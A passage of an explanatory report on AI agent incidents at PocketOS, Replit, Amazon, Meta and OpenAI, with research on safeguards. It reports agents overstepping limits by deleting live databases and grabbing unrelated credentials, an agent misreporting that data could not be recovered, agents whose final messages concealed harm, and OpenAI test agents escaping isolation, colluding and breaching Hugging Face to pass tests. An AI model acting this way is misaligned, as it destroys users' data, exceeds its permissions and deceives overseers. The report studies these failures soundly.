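Difficult code may need many engineers and also fail often. Reassigning that code to one team would not make it less difficult and might lose useful expertise. Heavily used code may also produce more failure reports because more customers run it. Or the bugs may come first, and more engineers then work on the code to fix them.

Greiler and colleagues provide some evidence against the last explanation. They left bug fixes out of their ownership measures, and including them made little difference. Their ownership models also did far better than a model based only on the number of edits, so ownership was not just a proxy for how often code changed. Neither check rules out difficulty as the common cause. None of these studies ran the stronger test of randomly assigning some components to a single team and others to several, then comparing their failures.

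The cause hardly matters when choosing what to test. A company with time to inspect 200 files can reasonably start with those that many people have edited and nobody owns. But it needs much better evidence before reorganizing its departments to prevent faults.

### When one team's estimate becomes another team's fact

Records of code changes cover only part of what can go wrong with AI, since a model's output can change without any edit by the team that relies on it. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) argues that the most serious failures with the least protection arise at a *boundary*, where one team or organization relies on what another supplies. One example is the boundary between an AI laboratory and an outside partner that tests its models. The danger comes when one side supplies an uncertain output and the other treats it as fact, as Australia's Robodebt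 scheme did with averaged incomes.

Suppose the retailer's fraud team builds a model that scores each refund request from 0 to 1, and the payments team automatically refuses any request above 0.7. If the scores are accurate probabilities of fraud, about 27 of every 100 requests that score 0.73 are honest. The payments software refuses them all, because the payments team treats the fraud team's estimate as a final decision.

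An update to the model can make this worse without either team noticing. Suppose honest requests used to score between 0.2 and 0.4. After the update they still average 0.3, but some now score 0.8, and the payments software starts refusing them. The fraud team sees scores within the permitted range, and the payments team receives them in the usual format, so the refusals look like a bug in the payments software. Iyer expects the search for the cause to take weeks. Restoring the old model would not pay the customers already refused, and it may not be either team's job to find them.

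Iyer rates how well a team is prepared for such failures, giving 0, 1 or 2 points each for detection, containment and escalation. A hidden change like the one above gets 0 for detection because it triggers no alarm, 1 for containment because someone can eventually restore the old model, and 0 for escalation because nobody owns the problem, for a total of 1 out of 6. The total rises to 3 if the receiving team checks how uncertain the model's scores are and takes responsibility for what it accepts. Technology and structure both matter here, because the faulty scores look normal but a team with the right checks could still notice them.

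These results come from a model. Iyer derived the scores from written descriptions of three types of team and a set of imagined failures, and did not observe how any team handled a failure. For teams built around AI agents, five of 15 failures scored 2 points or fewer, the lowest band. Ordinary software teams and mixed teams had none in that band. Most of the boundary failures, which were scored separately, also fell in the lowest band when the receiving team assumed certainty.

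The central finding depends on the assumption that nobody in these AI teams owns the agreed behavior of the tools an agent uses, the full chain of its actions, or the boundary with other teams. When Iyer gave each of the three an owner and changed nothing else, all five of the lowest scores disappeared. Iyer reports this dependence and treats it as a strength because it shows which assumption needs evidence. Since the model assumes that owners are missing, it cannot show that missing owners are common in real companies.

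The evidence for the premise is weak. Three engineering managers reviewed the framework and found nearly all of it recognizable. Iyer matched each of six failure types to a public incident, which shows that such failures happen but not how often the boundary had no owner. The claim that boundary failures are the most serious has even less support, because the scoring doesn't measure harm. The comparison between teams depends on leaving out failures that a given type of team cannot have. When every failure is included for every team, ordinary software teams rank worst.

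Iyer's remedy is still sensible. The two teams would jointly name an owner for the boundary, monitor changes in the spread of the outputs, and give someone the authority to correct decisions already based on faulty outputs. Two of the three managers wanted receiving teams to allow for uncertainty but did not expect them to. A company with many such boundaries could test the remedy by appointing owners at a random half of them and comparing how long errors go unnoticed in each half.

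## PocketOS and Replit: agents that deleted live databases

In a small company, one person may do the work of several departments, and the most important boundaries are between the company and its suppliers. AI coding agents deleted the live databases of two such companies, SaaStr in July 2025 and PocketOS in April 2026. Both owners noticed quickly and got their data back, though for a while each had reason to think it was gone.

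### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting company, and used the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The day after the agent deleted the database, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described what happened in a post on X titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

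On Friday, April 24, 2026, the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the software. When a login credential did not match, the agent set out to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage unit that holds a database. It looked for an API token, a string of characters that lets one program send commands to another, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every command in the company's Railway account. The agent sent one command, volumeDelete, and Railway required no confirmation. The command took nine seconds to delete the volume, which held the production database, the live one that customers relied on.

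Railway kept the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they disappeared too. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, on X within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild them from payment histories, calendars and emails.

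Crane and Cooper both say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of their getting in touch on Sunday, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). Railway's Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer had all its data again. Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups", and the deletion had made the backups look unavailable on screen. Many accounts leave out the recovery. *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, by Jacobs, reported that three months of data were permanently lost. The OECD's entry in a public incident database, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, still lists significant data loss and no recovery.

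PocketOS was therefore without three months of data for about two days. The 30 minutes started after Crane's first message on Friday. Crane's post is inconsistent about that first contact, since it quotes an early reply from Cooper but later complains that Cooper had not responded publicly. Either way, the detection delay was ten minutes at most, and finding someone who could restore the data took far longer.

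At least one Railway employee knew about the danger before the PocketOS deletion. On April 13, eleven days earlier, another customer had used the same command on the wrong volume and lost production data. In that customer's support thread, *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a Railway employee explained that volumes deleted through the dashboard could be recovered for 48 hours, but that the API deleted them immediately and permanently. The employee did not mention disaster backups, and the forum's software later marked the thread as solved. The hazard had surfaced at team level, but Railway added the 48-hour delay to the API only after the PocketOS deletion. It is unclear whether the employee passed the warning on.

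### The code freeze at Replit

Jason Lemkin, founder of the business software community SaaStr, was trying out an agent from Replit, a company whose customers build and host apps by describing what they want. Tom's Hardware reports that on the ninth day, Lemkin discovered the agent had deleted a live database. According to SaaStr, the database had held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

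Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, and had given the agent eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no setting to enforce the freeze, so it existed only as text. SaaStr had also not realized that the development version of its app used the same database as the live one.

The agent then told Lemkin that it could not undo the deletion. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway, although the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* refers to permanent data loss. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

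Within 72 hours, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin was to receive compensation. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze.

Replit's documentation now says that the agent cannot modify the production database and can read only a read-only copy of it. Changes to the database's structure reach live data when the user approves them and publishes the app. However, some older apps that users had copied from other apps still shared a database with the original until Replit shut those databases down in June 2026.

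### One person in every role

Lemkin was the agent's user, the only reviewer of its work and the owner of the data. Crane, who founded the company, created the token and questioned the agent afterwards, was in much the same position. A larger company might divide this work among a developer, a reviewer and a database administrator, any of whom could object. When one person has all these roles, that person learns of a failure first-hand, but nobody else can ask why a powerful token is in a project file.

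An empty database is easy to notice at any company, so the two cases are better evidence of how a mistake gets past safeguards than of how quickly it surfaces. In both, the owner relied on written rules to keep the agent away from live data.

### Why an instruction is not an access control

A language model generates its next action from text that includes the instruction, the task, the files it has opened and the results of earlier steps. The instruction makes some actions less likely but doesn't make any of them impossible. If it prevents a forbidden command 99.9% of the time, an agent that faces the choice 1,000 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of running the command at least once, assuming the occasions are independent.

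An access control is a rule enforced by a system outside the agent, such as the database or the hosting service, which checks whether a program's credential allows each command and refuses those it does not. If an administrator gives the agent an account that can read tables but not change them, every attempt to delete a table fails, however the agent interprets its task.

Instructions also tend to cover only what their writer thought of. The rule that Crane's agent quoted afterwards prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the agent had to infer that the rule's purpose extended to it. An administrator can instead set access controls to refuse everything not expressly allowed.

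*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same distinction to insurance. It does not count a policy or prompt as a control boundary if the AI system can still carry out the prohibited action. A permission rule that blocks deletions would count, as would a requirement for approval from a separate identity.

The guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) states that "authority, not instruction, defines blast radius." But its evidence on containment comes from incident reports and individual organizations' experiences, with no controlled comparison.

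In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) have since rebuilt reported incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the suspected cause. In their Replit scenario, a user asks an agent to fix a search function during a code freeze. The project's automated tests recreate a table in the live database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix erases 1,206 records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database. Current models erased the records in about half of the sessions with the live database and in none of the 15 control sessions. The freeze applied in both versions, so the difference came from the temporary database.

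The scenario differs somewhat from what happened to Lemkin. In SaaStr's account, the agent ran destructive commands after its database queries came back empty, and automated tests play no part. Instructions had some effect. When Wang and colleagues ran the scenario three times in each of two commercial coding tools, Codex CLI and Claude Code, neither erased the records, and both models asked for permission because of the freeze.

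Wang and colleagues then tried several remedies on the scenarios each model failed most often, where the five models caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. In the scenarios that included a rule, the models still caused harm in 67% to 80% of sessions when the user's message repeated the rule. When a warning after each tool output named the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only 1 session in 40, but other models still did so in as many as 62% of sessions.

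In separate tests of defenses, none of the five models caused harm when a simulated user had to confirm actions. However, at least one model, GPT-5.6-luna, completed a smaller share of tasks with confirmation (7 of 27) than with no defense (94 of 234).

### The model, the tool maker, the host or the customer

Crane mainly blamed Cursor and Railway. Cooper told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" with a fully permissioned token had called an outdated part of Railway's API. In sungkhum's forum thread, *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, another user blamed Crane for leaving the key in a random file. Neither Crane nor Cooper was neutral, since Crane had contacted lawyers and Cooper had a business to protect.

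A single change by any of the four parties would probably have been enough:

| Party | PocketOS | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stops and asks when the credential does not match | Asks before touching the database during a freeze |
| Tool maker | Cursor blocks deletion commands until a person approves them | Replit gives the agent a separate database |
| Host | Railway delays deletions through the API by 48 hours | Replit was also the host |
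| Customer | Crane keeps the token where the agent cannot read it | Lemkin keeps live data out of the trial |

There is good evidence against the model. In its system card for Opus 4.6, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior" when the model operated computers. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes the company as saying that the model aggressively acquired authentication tokens in internal trials, which is close to what happened at PocketOS.

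The agent's own "confession" adds little. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* explains that a model generates such text from patterns in its training data and the conversation. Agents' reports can also omit or deny harm. Wang and colleagues found that the final message did so in 77 of 136 harmful sessions with Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Using a newer model does not fully prevent these failures. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5, a later model, destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, differences between scenarios explained 75% of the variation in harm rates, and differences between models explained only 2%. But all five models were recent, and older or weaker ones failed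 in 23 scenarios that the five had handled safely. The five also differed in how well they followed explicit rules. In eight scenarios based on cases where an agent had broken an explicit rule, the two GPT models caused no harm, while the other three caused harm in 23% to 30% of sessions.

Cursor had advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) found no public statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion. Approval prompts work only if someone leaves them on and reads them, and a founder with many other jobs has limited time to do so.

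Railway's 48-hour delay now protects all its customers, whichever model they use, but only when a whole volume is deleted. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a later customer who had deleted data with a command inside the database asked for the same recovery PocketOS had received. A Railway employee answered that the two cases were very different, because the PocketOS agent had deleted the whole volume. The delay would probably not have helped Lemkin either, because his agent ran its commands against the database itself.

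Crane and Railway disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be restricted and that nothing warned how much this one could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, some limited to a single project or environment, but admitted that this option was not obvious when creating a token. Both have a point. A token limited to staging would probably have failed against a production volume. But the project tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where a program can act, not which commands it can use, so Crane apparently could not have made one that could only manage web domains.

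Excessive access therefore best explains both losses, and supplier and customer share responsibility for it. *Rethinking Autonomy* (2025) similarly attributes the Replit loss to poor separation of environments, excessive permissions and missing human approval, as well as to the model. A more careful model would have made the deletions less likely, but a separate database or a restricted token would have protected the live data even if the model was careless.

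### Why small companies dominate the public stories

A founder can publicize a loss without permission and may need the attention. Crane invited reporters to get in touch in a post that drew more than 6.8 million views, and Railway recovered the data the day after the post appeared. An employee of a large company usually needs approval to discuss an outage in public and can ask colleagues to restore the data.

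Near misses attract even less attention. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers on an unnamed team who had switched off their agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. Two of the agents then ran DROP TABLE, a command that deletes a table, on production systems. Both tables were temporary and the developers intended to rebuild them, so the team lost nothing and had no reason to tell anyone. On another task, agents with the same access could have deleted data the team needed.

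Most small companies' losses do not become news either. The customer who deleted the wrong Railway volume on April 13 lost production data through the same command as PocketOS and got one reply on a support forum. The customer said a person had sent the command, so reporters had no AI failure to cover.

Wang and colleagues warn that their catalog of incidents probably over-represents the kind that people write about. Small companies may also suffer more of these losses because fewer people stand between an agent and the data. Researchers would need to know how many companies of each size give agents such access, and how many of those lose data, to separate the two explanations. Large companies have incidents too, including an outage at Amazon that involved its coding agent Kiro.

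## Amazon and Meta: agents inside large engineering organizations

Unlike PocketOS, Amazon and Meta have thousands of engineers, people to review changes, and staff whose job is to respond when something breaks. Both still had failures connected with their AI tools between December 2025 and June 2026. Most public information about them comes from leaked documents, anonymous employees and the companies' replies, which conflict on several points.

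### The Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes to a live system. AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows customers their spending, then failed in one of the two AWS regions in mainland China. The Financial Times first reported the interruption in February 2026 and said it lasted 13 hours. Four people told the newspaper that the agent had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment", the setup in which the service ran.

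Techzine's *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems* gives the fullest summary of what these sources said. Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer operating them and gave the tools the same permissions as the engineer. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which such changes normally require. Amazon had set a goal that 80% of its developers use AI for coding at least once a week and was monitoring whether they did. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

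Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", namely misconfigured access controls, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It added that no customer had inquired about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorization by default, but the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted an environment.

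In both accounts, an engineer's permissions determined what Kiro could do. The newspaper's sources say agents generally receive their operator's permissions, whereas Amazon describes one badly configured role. If Amazon is right, correcting that role removes most of the danger, but other agents at the company could do similar damage if the sources are right.

Amazon's remedy went beyond the one role to include staff training and mandatory peer review for access to production systems. The Stack noted that Amazon did not specify who counts as a peer or whether the review rule covers access by agents.

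The Financial Times also reported an earlier AWS outage that involved another AI assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened, but in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

### The retail outages of March 2026

On March 2, 2026, Amazon's retail site began showing wrong delivery times at checkout. On March 5, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for about six hours. Amazon reportedly lost 120,000 orders in the first outage and 6.3 million in the second (Canadian Occupational Safety, *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages*). The two outages were among four high-severity incidents in a single week (Roytburg, 2026, *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*).

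Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce infrastructure, devoted part of a weekly operations meeting on March 10 to the outages. A document for the meeting listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed the reference before the meeting. Roytburg credits this report to the Financial Times, while Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, and Tech Brew's *A vibe check for AI coding* (2026) credit it to CNBC.

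Nobody has explained the removal publicly. An editor may have wanted to protect the reputation of Amazon's tools, or may have thought the evidence too weak. Treadwell had an interest in the tools' success, since he had co-signed the memo described in The Star's *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025). But he told staff that Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards for generative AI, so he probably wasn't trying to hide the problem from them.

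Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that case, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say which outage this was. NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that the AI assistant Q contributed to the March 2 outage. If both accounts are correct, the March 2 outage was probably the one involving the wiki advice.

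According to the same documents, the March 5 outage was caused by a change that someone deployed without going through the formal documentation and approval process. It accounted for about 98% of the orders lost in the two outages. On this evidence, skipping that process was enough to cause the far more expensive failure, without any involvement of AI.

Amazon also disputes reports of new approval rules. The Financial Times reported that Treadwell's briefing note required senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denied this, and Amazon said in its own statement that there were no new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. However, the Business Insider documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, under which two people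 must review each change.

Amazon's denial is compatible with the reset because Amazon denied only a rule aimed at AI users, and the reset applies to changes in critical systems whether or not an engineer used AI. The sign-off rule remains in dispute.

| Event | Agreed | Disputed or unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Kiro outage, December 2025 | Cost Explorer failed in one region, and an engineer's permissions were too broad | Whether Kiro deleted an environment, and whether agents routinely had their operators' permissions |
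| Second incident reported with it | It happened within Amazon | Whether it happened at AWS |
| Retail outages, March 2026 | An engineer in one incident followed bad advice from an AI tool | Whether AI-assisted changes contributed to a longer series of outages |
| Response to the retail outages | Amazon updated its internal guidance | Whether junior engineers need senior approval for AI-assisted changes |

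### Wrong advice on a Meta forum

In March 2026, an engineer at Meta used an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted an answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information, which cited internal communications and an incident report. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for nearly two hours employees without authorization could see sensitive company and user data, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026). Meta classed the incident as SEV1, the second-highest level on its scale according to Futurism. Meta said nobody had mishandled user data.

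Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton emphasized the human role in the incident. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), Clayton said that the employee knew from a footer that a bot had written the answer, and that the agent had done nothing except respond. Clayton added that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or checking further.

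The agent's only change to Meta's systems was a forum post, which nobody had approved. If the agent had shown its draft only to the engineer who requested the analysis, that engineer could have read it before anyone acted on it, though he or she might also have missed the error. Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission* says Meta's internal report also mentioned other, unspecified issues that led to the exposure, so one employee's trust in a bot doesn't fully explain it.

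### Advice that bypasses change control

*Change control* means testing, reviewing and approving a change before it takes effect on a live system. A company can add stricter checks for changes that an AI makes, such as a restricted account, a request for confirmation before each action, or a special review of AI-written code. These checks work only if the AI makes the change itself. If it only gives advice, an engineer makes the change from their own account, and the access system treats it as an ordinary action by an authorized person.

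In the wiki incident, someone at Amazon let a page go out of date, the AI tool drew a wrong conclusion from it, and an engineer acted on that conclusion. A rule requiring extra review of AI-written code would not have applied, because the incident involved no such code. At Meta, a rule prohibiting agents from changing access permissions would not have applied either, because the agent didn't change any.

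An AI tool's summary of an old wiki page can leave out the page's date and author, which makes the engineer in the middle a weaker safeguard. Without those details, the engineer may not notice that the page is old or know whom to ask whether it is still accurate, and may treat an uncertain answer as fact, as in Iyer's boundary failures. Meta's footer labeled the answer as written by a bot, which gave readers a reason to be careful but didn't help them find the mistake.

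In the Kiro outage, by contrast, the agent acted with the authority of the engineer's role, so the access system again had no basis for applying stricter rules than it would to the engineer.

A rule requiring senior approval for "AI-assisted" changes, like the one Amazon denies introducing, would have a similar weakness. It would work only if engineers said when an AI had helped them, and an engineer who read an AI's answer before writing a change by hand might not think of the change as AI-assisted.

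Checks that apply to every change avoid this problem. Under the reset, two people review each change to a critical system, whether the idea came from an engineer's memory, a wiki or an agent. Meta could likewise require a data set's owner to approve any change that gives more people access to it. But two reviewers who rely on the same outdated wiki may both approve the mistake, and the March 5 outage shows that people can skip an existing approval process. Treadwell promised both AI-driven safeguards and "deterministic" ones, meaning fixed rules that software enforces. The fixed rules would be harder to skip, provided that engineers can't switch them off.

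### Usage targets as pressure on review

Reviewers also need more time when AI helps a team write more changes. Suppose a team has 20 hours a week for review and produces 40 changes, so each gets half an hour. If AI doubles the number of changes and the team adds no reviewers, each gets 15 minutes. A manager who tracks only how much the team uses AI will see an improvement but not the shorter reviews.

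Both companies tracked AI use closely. In early 2026, Amazon began ranking employees on internal leaderboards by their use of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards* describes staff who automated unnecessary tasks to raise their token counts. Some did so with MeshClaw, an in-house tool for building agents that can trigger code deployments. An employee who uses such a tool only to improve a ranking has little reason to examine its output.

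A Meta employee built a leaderboard that covered about 85,000 workers. It showed more than 60 trillion tokens used in 30 days (Fortune, 2026), an average of roughly 700 million per worker.

Amazon told employees that token counts would not affect their performance reviews, but several suspected that managers looked at them anyway. An engineering manager at Meta told Orosz (2026, *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?*) that managers there did look at token counts, and that low use counted against engineers who already seemed to have little impact, while high use helped those who were doing well.

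Amazon's leaders were aware of the risk. People Matters reports that an internal Amazon document on AI use cites Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. The company therefore also tracked what employees produced with the tools and how they felt about them. These measures would not necessarily show whether anyone had read an agent's work before it went live.

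Some direct testimony suggests that code review suffered. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people had become so reliant on AI that they "stop reviewing the code altogether". In a SonarSource survey of 1,100 developers, cited by TechTarget, 96% did not trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before committing it. SonarSource sells code-checking software, so it benefits from such a result. Amazon cut about 30,000 corporate jobs between October 2025 and January 2026. The newsletter Last Week in AWS objected that the peer review Amazon promised after the Kiro outage depended on the people it was laying off. However, Roytburg describes the October cuts as mostly middle managers, who may not have reviewed much code.

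None of this proves that usage targets caused the outages. An engineer can meet a weekly target by asking an AI tool one question, without giving it access to a live system. The reports of inflated token counts date from May 2026, after the outages. However, the targets may have made it normal to accept an AI's help with little scrutiny. Amazon could test this by comparing how long reviewers spent on each change before and after it set the targets, in teams with high and low pressure to use AI.

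### Hours to notice a failure, months to notice a pattern

Someone had to notice each failure before it could be fixed, so detection took at most 13 hours for the Kiro outage, six hours for the March 5 outage and two hours for the Meta exposure. It probably took much less time in each case, since part of those hours went into repairs.

It is less clear where the failures surfaced. No customer contacted Amazon about the Kiro outage, so its own staff or monitoring systems probably noticed it first. Rogelberg notes that on March 5, users filed more than 22,000 reports with Downdetector, an outage-tracking website. Some of those shoppers may have noticed the problem before Amazon did.

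Both companies have people who respond to failures and the authority to repair them, while Crane at PocketOS had to find someone at his hosting company who could. Amazon also reviews incidents, even those that have not affected customers, through a process it calls Correction of Error. That helps explain the fast response, but the type of failure also matters. A checkout page that doesn't load would be obvious at almost any retailer, so the Amazon outages provide little evidence about whether a large organization is better at noticing mistakes.

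The exposure at Meta is more informative because nothing stops working when too many employees can open a file, so someone or something was evidently watching for it. Meta has not published who or what detected the exposure.

Meta exposed internal data again in June 2026, with no agent involved. In April it had begun recording keystrokes, mouse clicks and screen contents on US employees' laptops to train AI models to use computers as people do. A security notice in June told staff that employee data in 45,000 database tables had been open to anyone in the company. According to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, the tables included private conversations and performance data. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly accessed any of the data.

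A month earlier, more than 1,600 employees had signed a petition against the program, warning of "breaches and unauthorized disclosure". They were predicting a type of accident and may not have known of any open table, so the petition did not detect this failure, but it gave executives a good reason to test who could read the data. Before the exposure became known, Meta responded to the protests with more exemptions, such as letting staff pause the recording during sensitive tasks. Pausing reduced how much data the company collected about a person but did not secure the data it had already stored.

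Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, admitted that the program had fallen short of the standards in its own privacy review. Meta therefore had suitable requirements at the process level but ran the program without meeting them. The company then suspended it, according to the OECD's *Meta Pauses AI Employee Monitoring Program After Internal Data Leak*. The tables were open for an unknown period of up to about three months, since the recording began only in April. Meta may therefore have taken far longer to notice this exposure than the two-hour one in March, despite the warning.

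Patterns across several failures also take longer to recognize than single failures. Amazon's staff dealt with each outage within hours, but the document that described a series of them going back to the third quarter of 2025 dates from March 2026, more than five months after that quarter ended. Perhaps someone at the company saw the pattern earlier. If AI-assisted changes were one of its causes, removing the mention of them from the document made that cause harder for the engineers at the meeting to see. As at NASA, this could happen without anyone intending to conceal anything.

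### What "user error" leaves out

As with the Cali crash, the cause assigned to the Kiro outage depends on where the investigator stops. That could be at the engineer who used the wrong role, whoever configured the role, the missing second approval, or the executives who wanted more people to use AI. Calling the outage "user error" places its origin at the team level. The missing approval belongs to the process level, and the usage target to the governance level.

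Orosz defends the emphasis on the user. If an engineer deletes two lines of code and a server crashes, nobody blames the text editor, and Orosz argues that an engineer who runs an agent without guardrails is just as responsible. There is also a practical argument for this position. An overly broad role is dangerous with or without AI, so correcting it protects the company from mistakes by people and agents alike. A company that blamed the AI might wait for a better model and leave the role unchanged.

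But the same role can carry a different risk when an agent uses it. Brent Ellis, an analyst at the research company Forrester, told Tech Brew that human operators understand what they should not do, while an AI will use whatever resources it can reach to achieve its goal. An engineer might hold an overly broad role for years and never consider deleting an environment to fix a minor fault. Orosz concedes that agents can cause damage in ways developers do not expect and that engineers are still learning how. A company that classifies the outage as "user error" may correct one role and never look for others that have been safe only because people were using them.

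The label also affects what a company can count. Amazon said it had no evidence that errors were more common with AI tools. Testing whether they are requires a record of which changes involved AI, including changes that engineers made by hand on an AI's advice. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes in a month, 6,000 of them with AI, and has 20 outages. If 12 of the outages followed AI-assisted changes, the outage rate is 0.2% with or without AI. If 18 did, the rate is 0.3% with AI and 0.05% without, a sixfold difference. A company that records all 20 only as user errors cannot tell which of these happened. Kasper Instruments similarly misclassified its customers' complaints.

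Amazon's actions suggest that its engineers looked beyond the label. After December it required peer review, and in March it acknowledged that its own systems had let a user's error spread more widely than it should have. The March explanation raises a useful question for any system about how much damage one mistaken change can do before something stops it. Amazon also sells Kiro to other companies, so it had a commercial reason to keep the agent out of its public explanation, whatever its engineers concluded internally.

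Meta's public explanation supports a narrow lesson, that employees should check what a bot tells them. That is good advice, but it still relies on employees to catch each wrong answer posted on the forum. The other issues in Meta's incident report may have led to broader repairs, such as a block on agents posting without approval. Meta has not published any such repairs, so other companies that run similar agents cannot copy them.

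## OpenAI: early warnings before the Hugging Face breach

Meta employees predicted a data exposure before anyone had found one, and staff at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also had early warning. They saw OpenAI's models misbehaving more than six weeks before the models harmed another company. In July 2026, during internal tests of hacking ability, the models escaped an environment meant to isolate them, cooperated through unapproved channels, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find a way to pass the tests.

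### Eight weeks of signals

According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the first warning signs came around May 26, when the company was still training several new research models. An internal team noticed an agent using a shared internal service to exchange messages with other agents, and saw cases of internet access that OpenAI had not allowed.

On June 27, about a month later, a security monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. On-call responders traced it to agents taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model tries to exploit software flaws. They found that the agents were using the shared service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The responders advised that there was no need to stop the test.

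The agents' heavy use of the service crashed it late on July 4. The next day, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it. They shut it down, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the weak points they had found. Hacking tests resumed on July 7. By July 8, agents had reached the internet again through a different route, and from July 11 to 13 they broke into Hugging Face's live systems.

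Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity again. While investigating on July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its response, and its investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. The two companies had been investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role on July 21.

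| Date | Who knew | Whom they could tell | Who could stop the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An unnamed internal team | Unclear | Unclear |
| June 27 | On-call responders | Leaders of incident response, who still did not know of the message board on July 5 | On-call staff gave advice, but OpenAI has not said who made the final decision |
| July 5–7 | Responders and their leaders, who knew that someone had taken over the service | Safety and alignment specialists | Responders shut down the service, but OpenAI has not said who let the tests resume |
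| July 11–13 | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Nobody | OpenAI, if it had known |
| July 16 | Hugging Face, then the public | OpenAI, if Hugging Face had known whose agents they were | OpenAI, which did not know of its role |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security responders | Executives | Responders, who began stopping the tests that day |
| July 20 | Both companies | Each other | OpenAI, which blocked the test entirely |

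The breach surfaced at Hugging Face at least three days before OpenAI's alert and four before OpenAI connected the alert to the breach. The alert went off because the agents had turned to OpenAI's own infrastructure, not because they had attacked Hugging Face. Otherwise, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" on July 25, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Four days later, Forlini (2026) noted in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI had still not said exactly when it realized its models were responsible. OpenAI gave the date four weeks later, in the technical report.

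### Where the signal was lost

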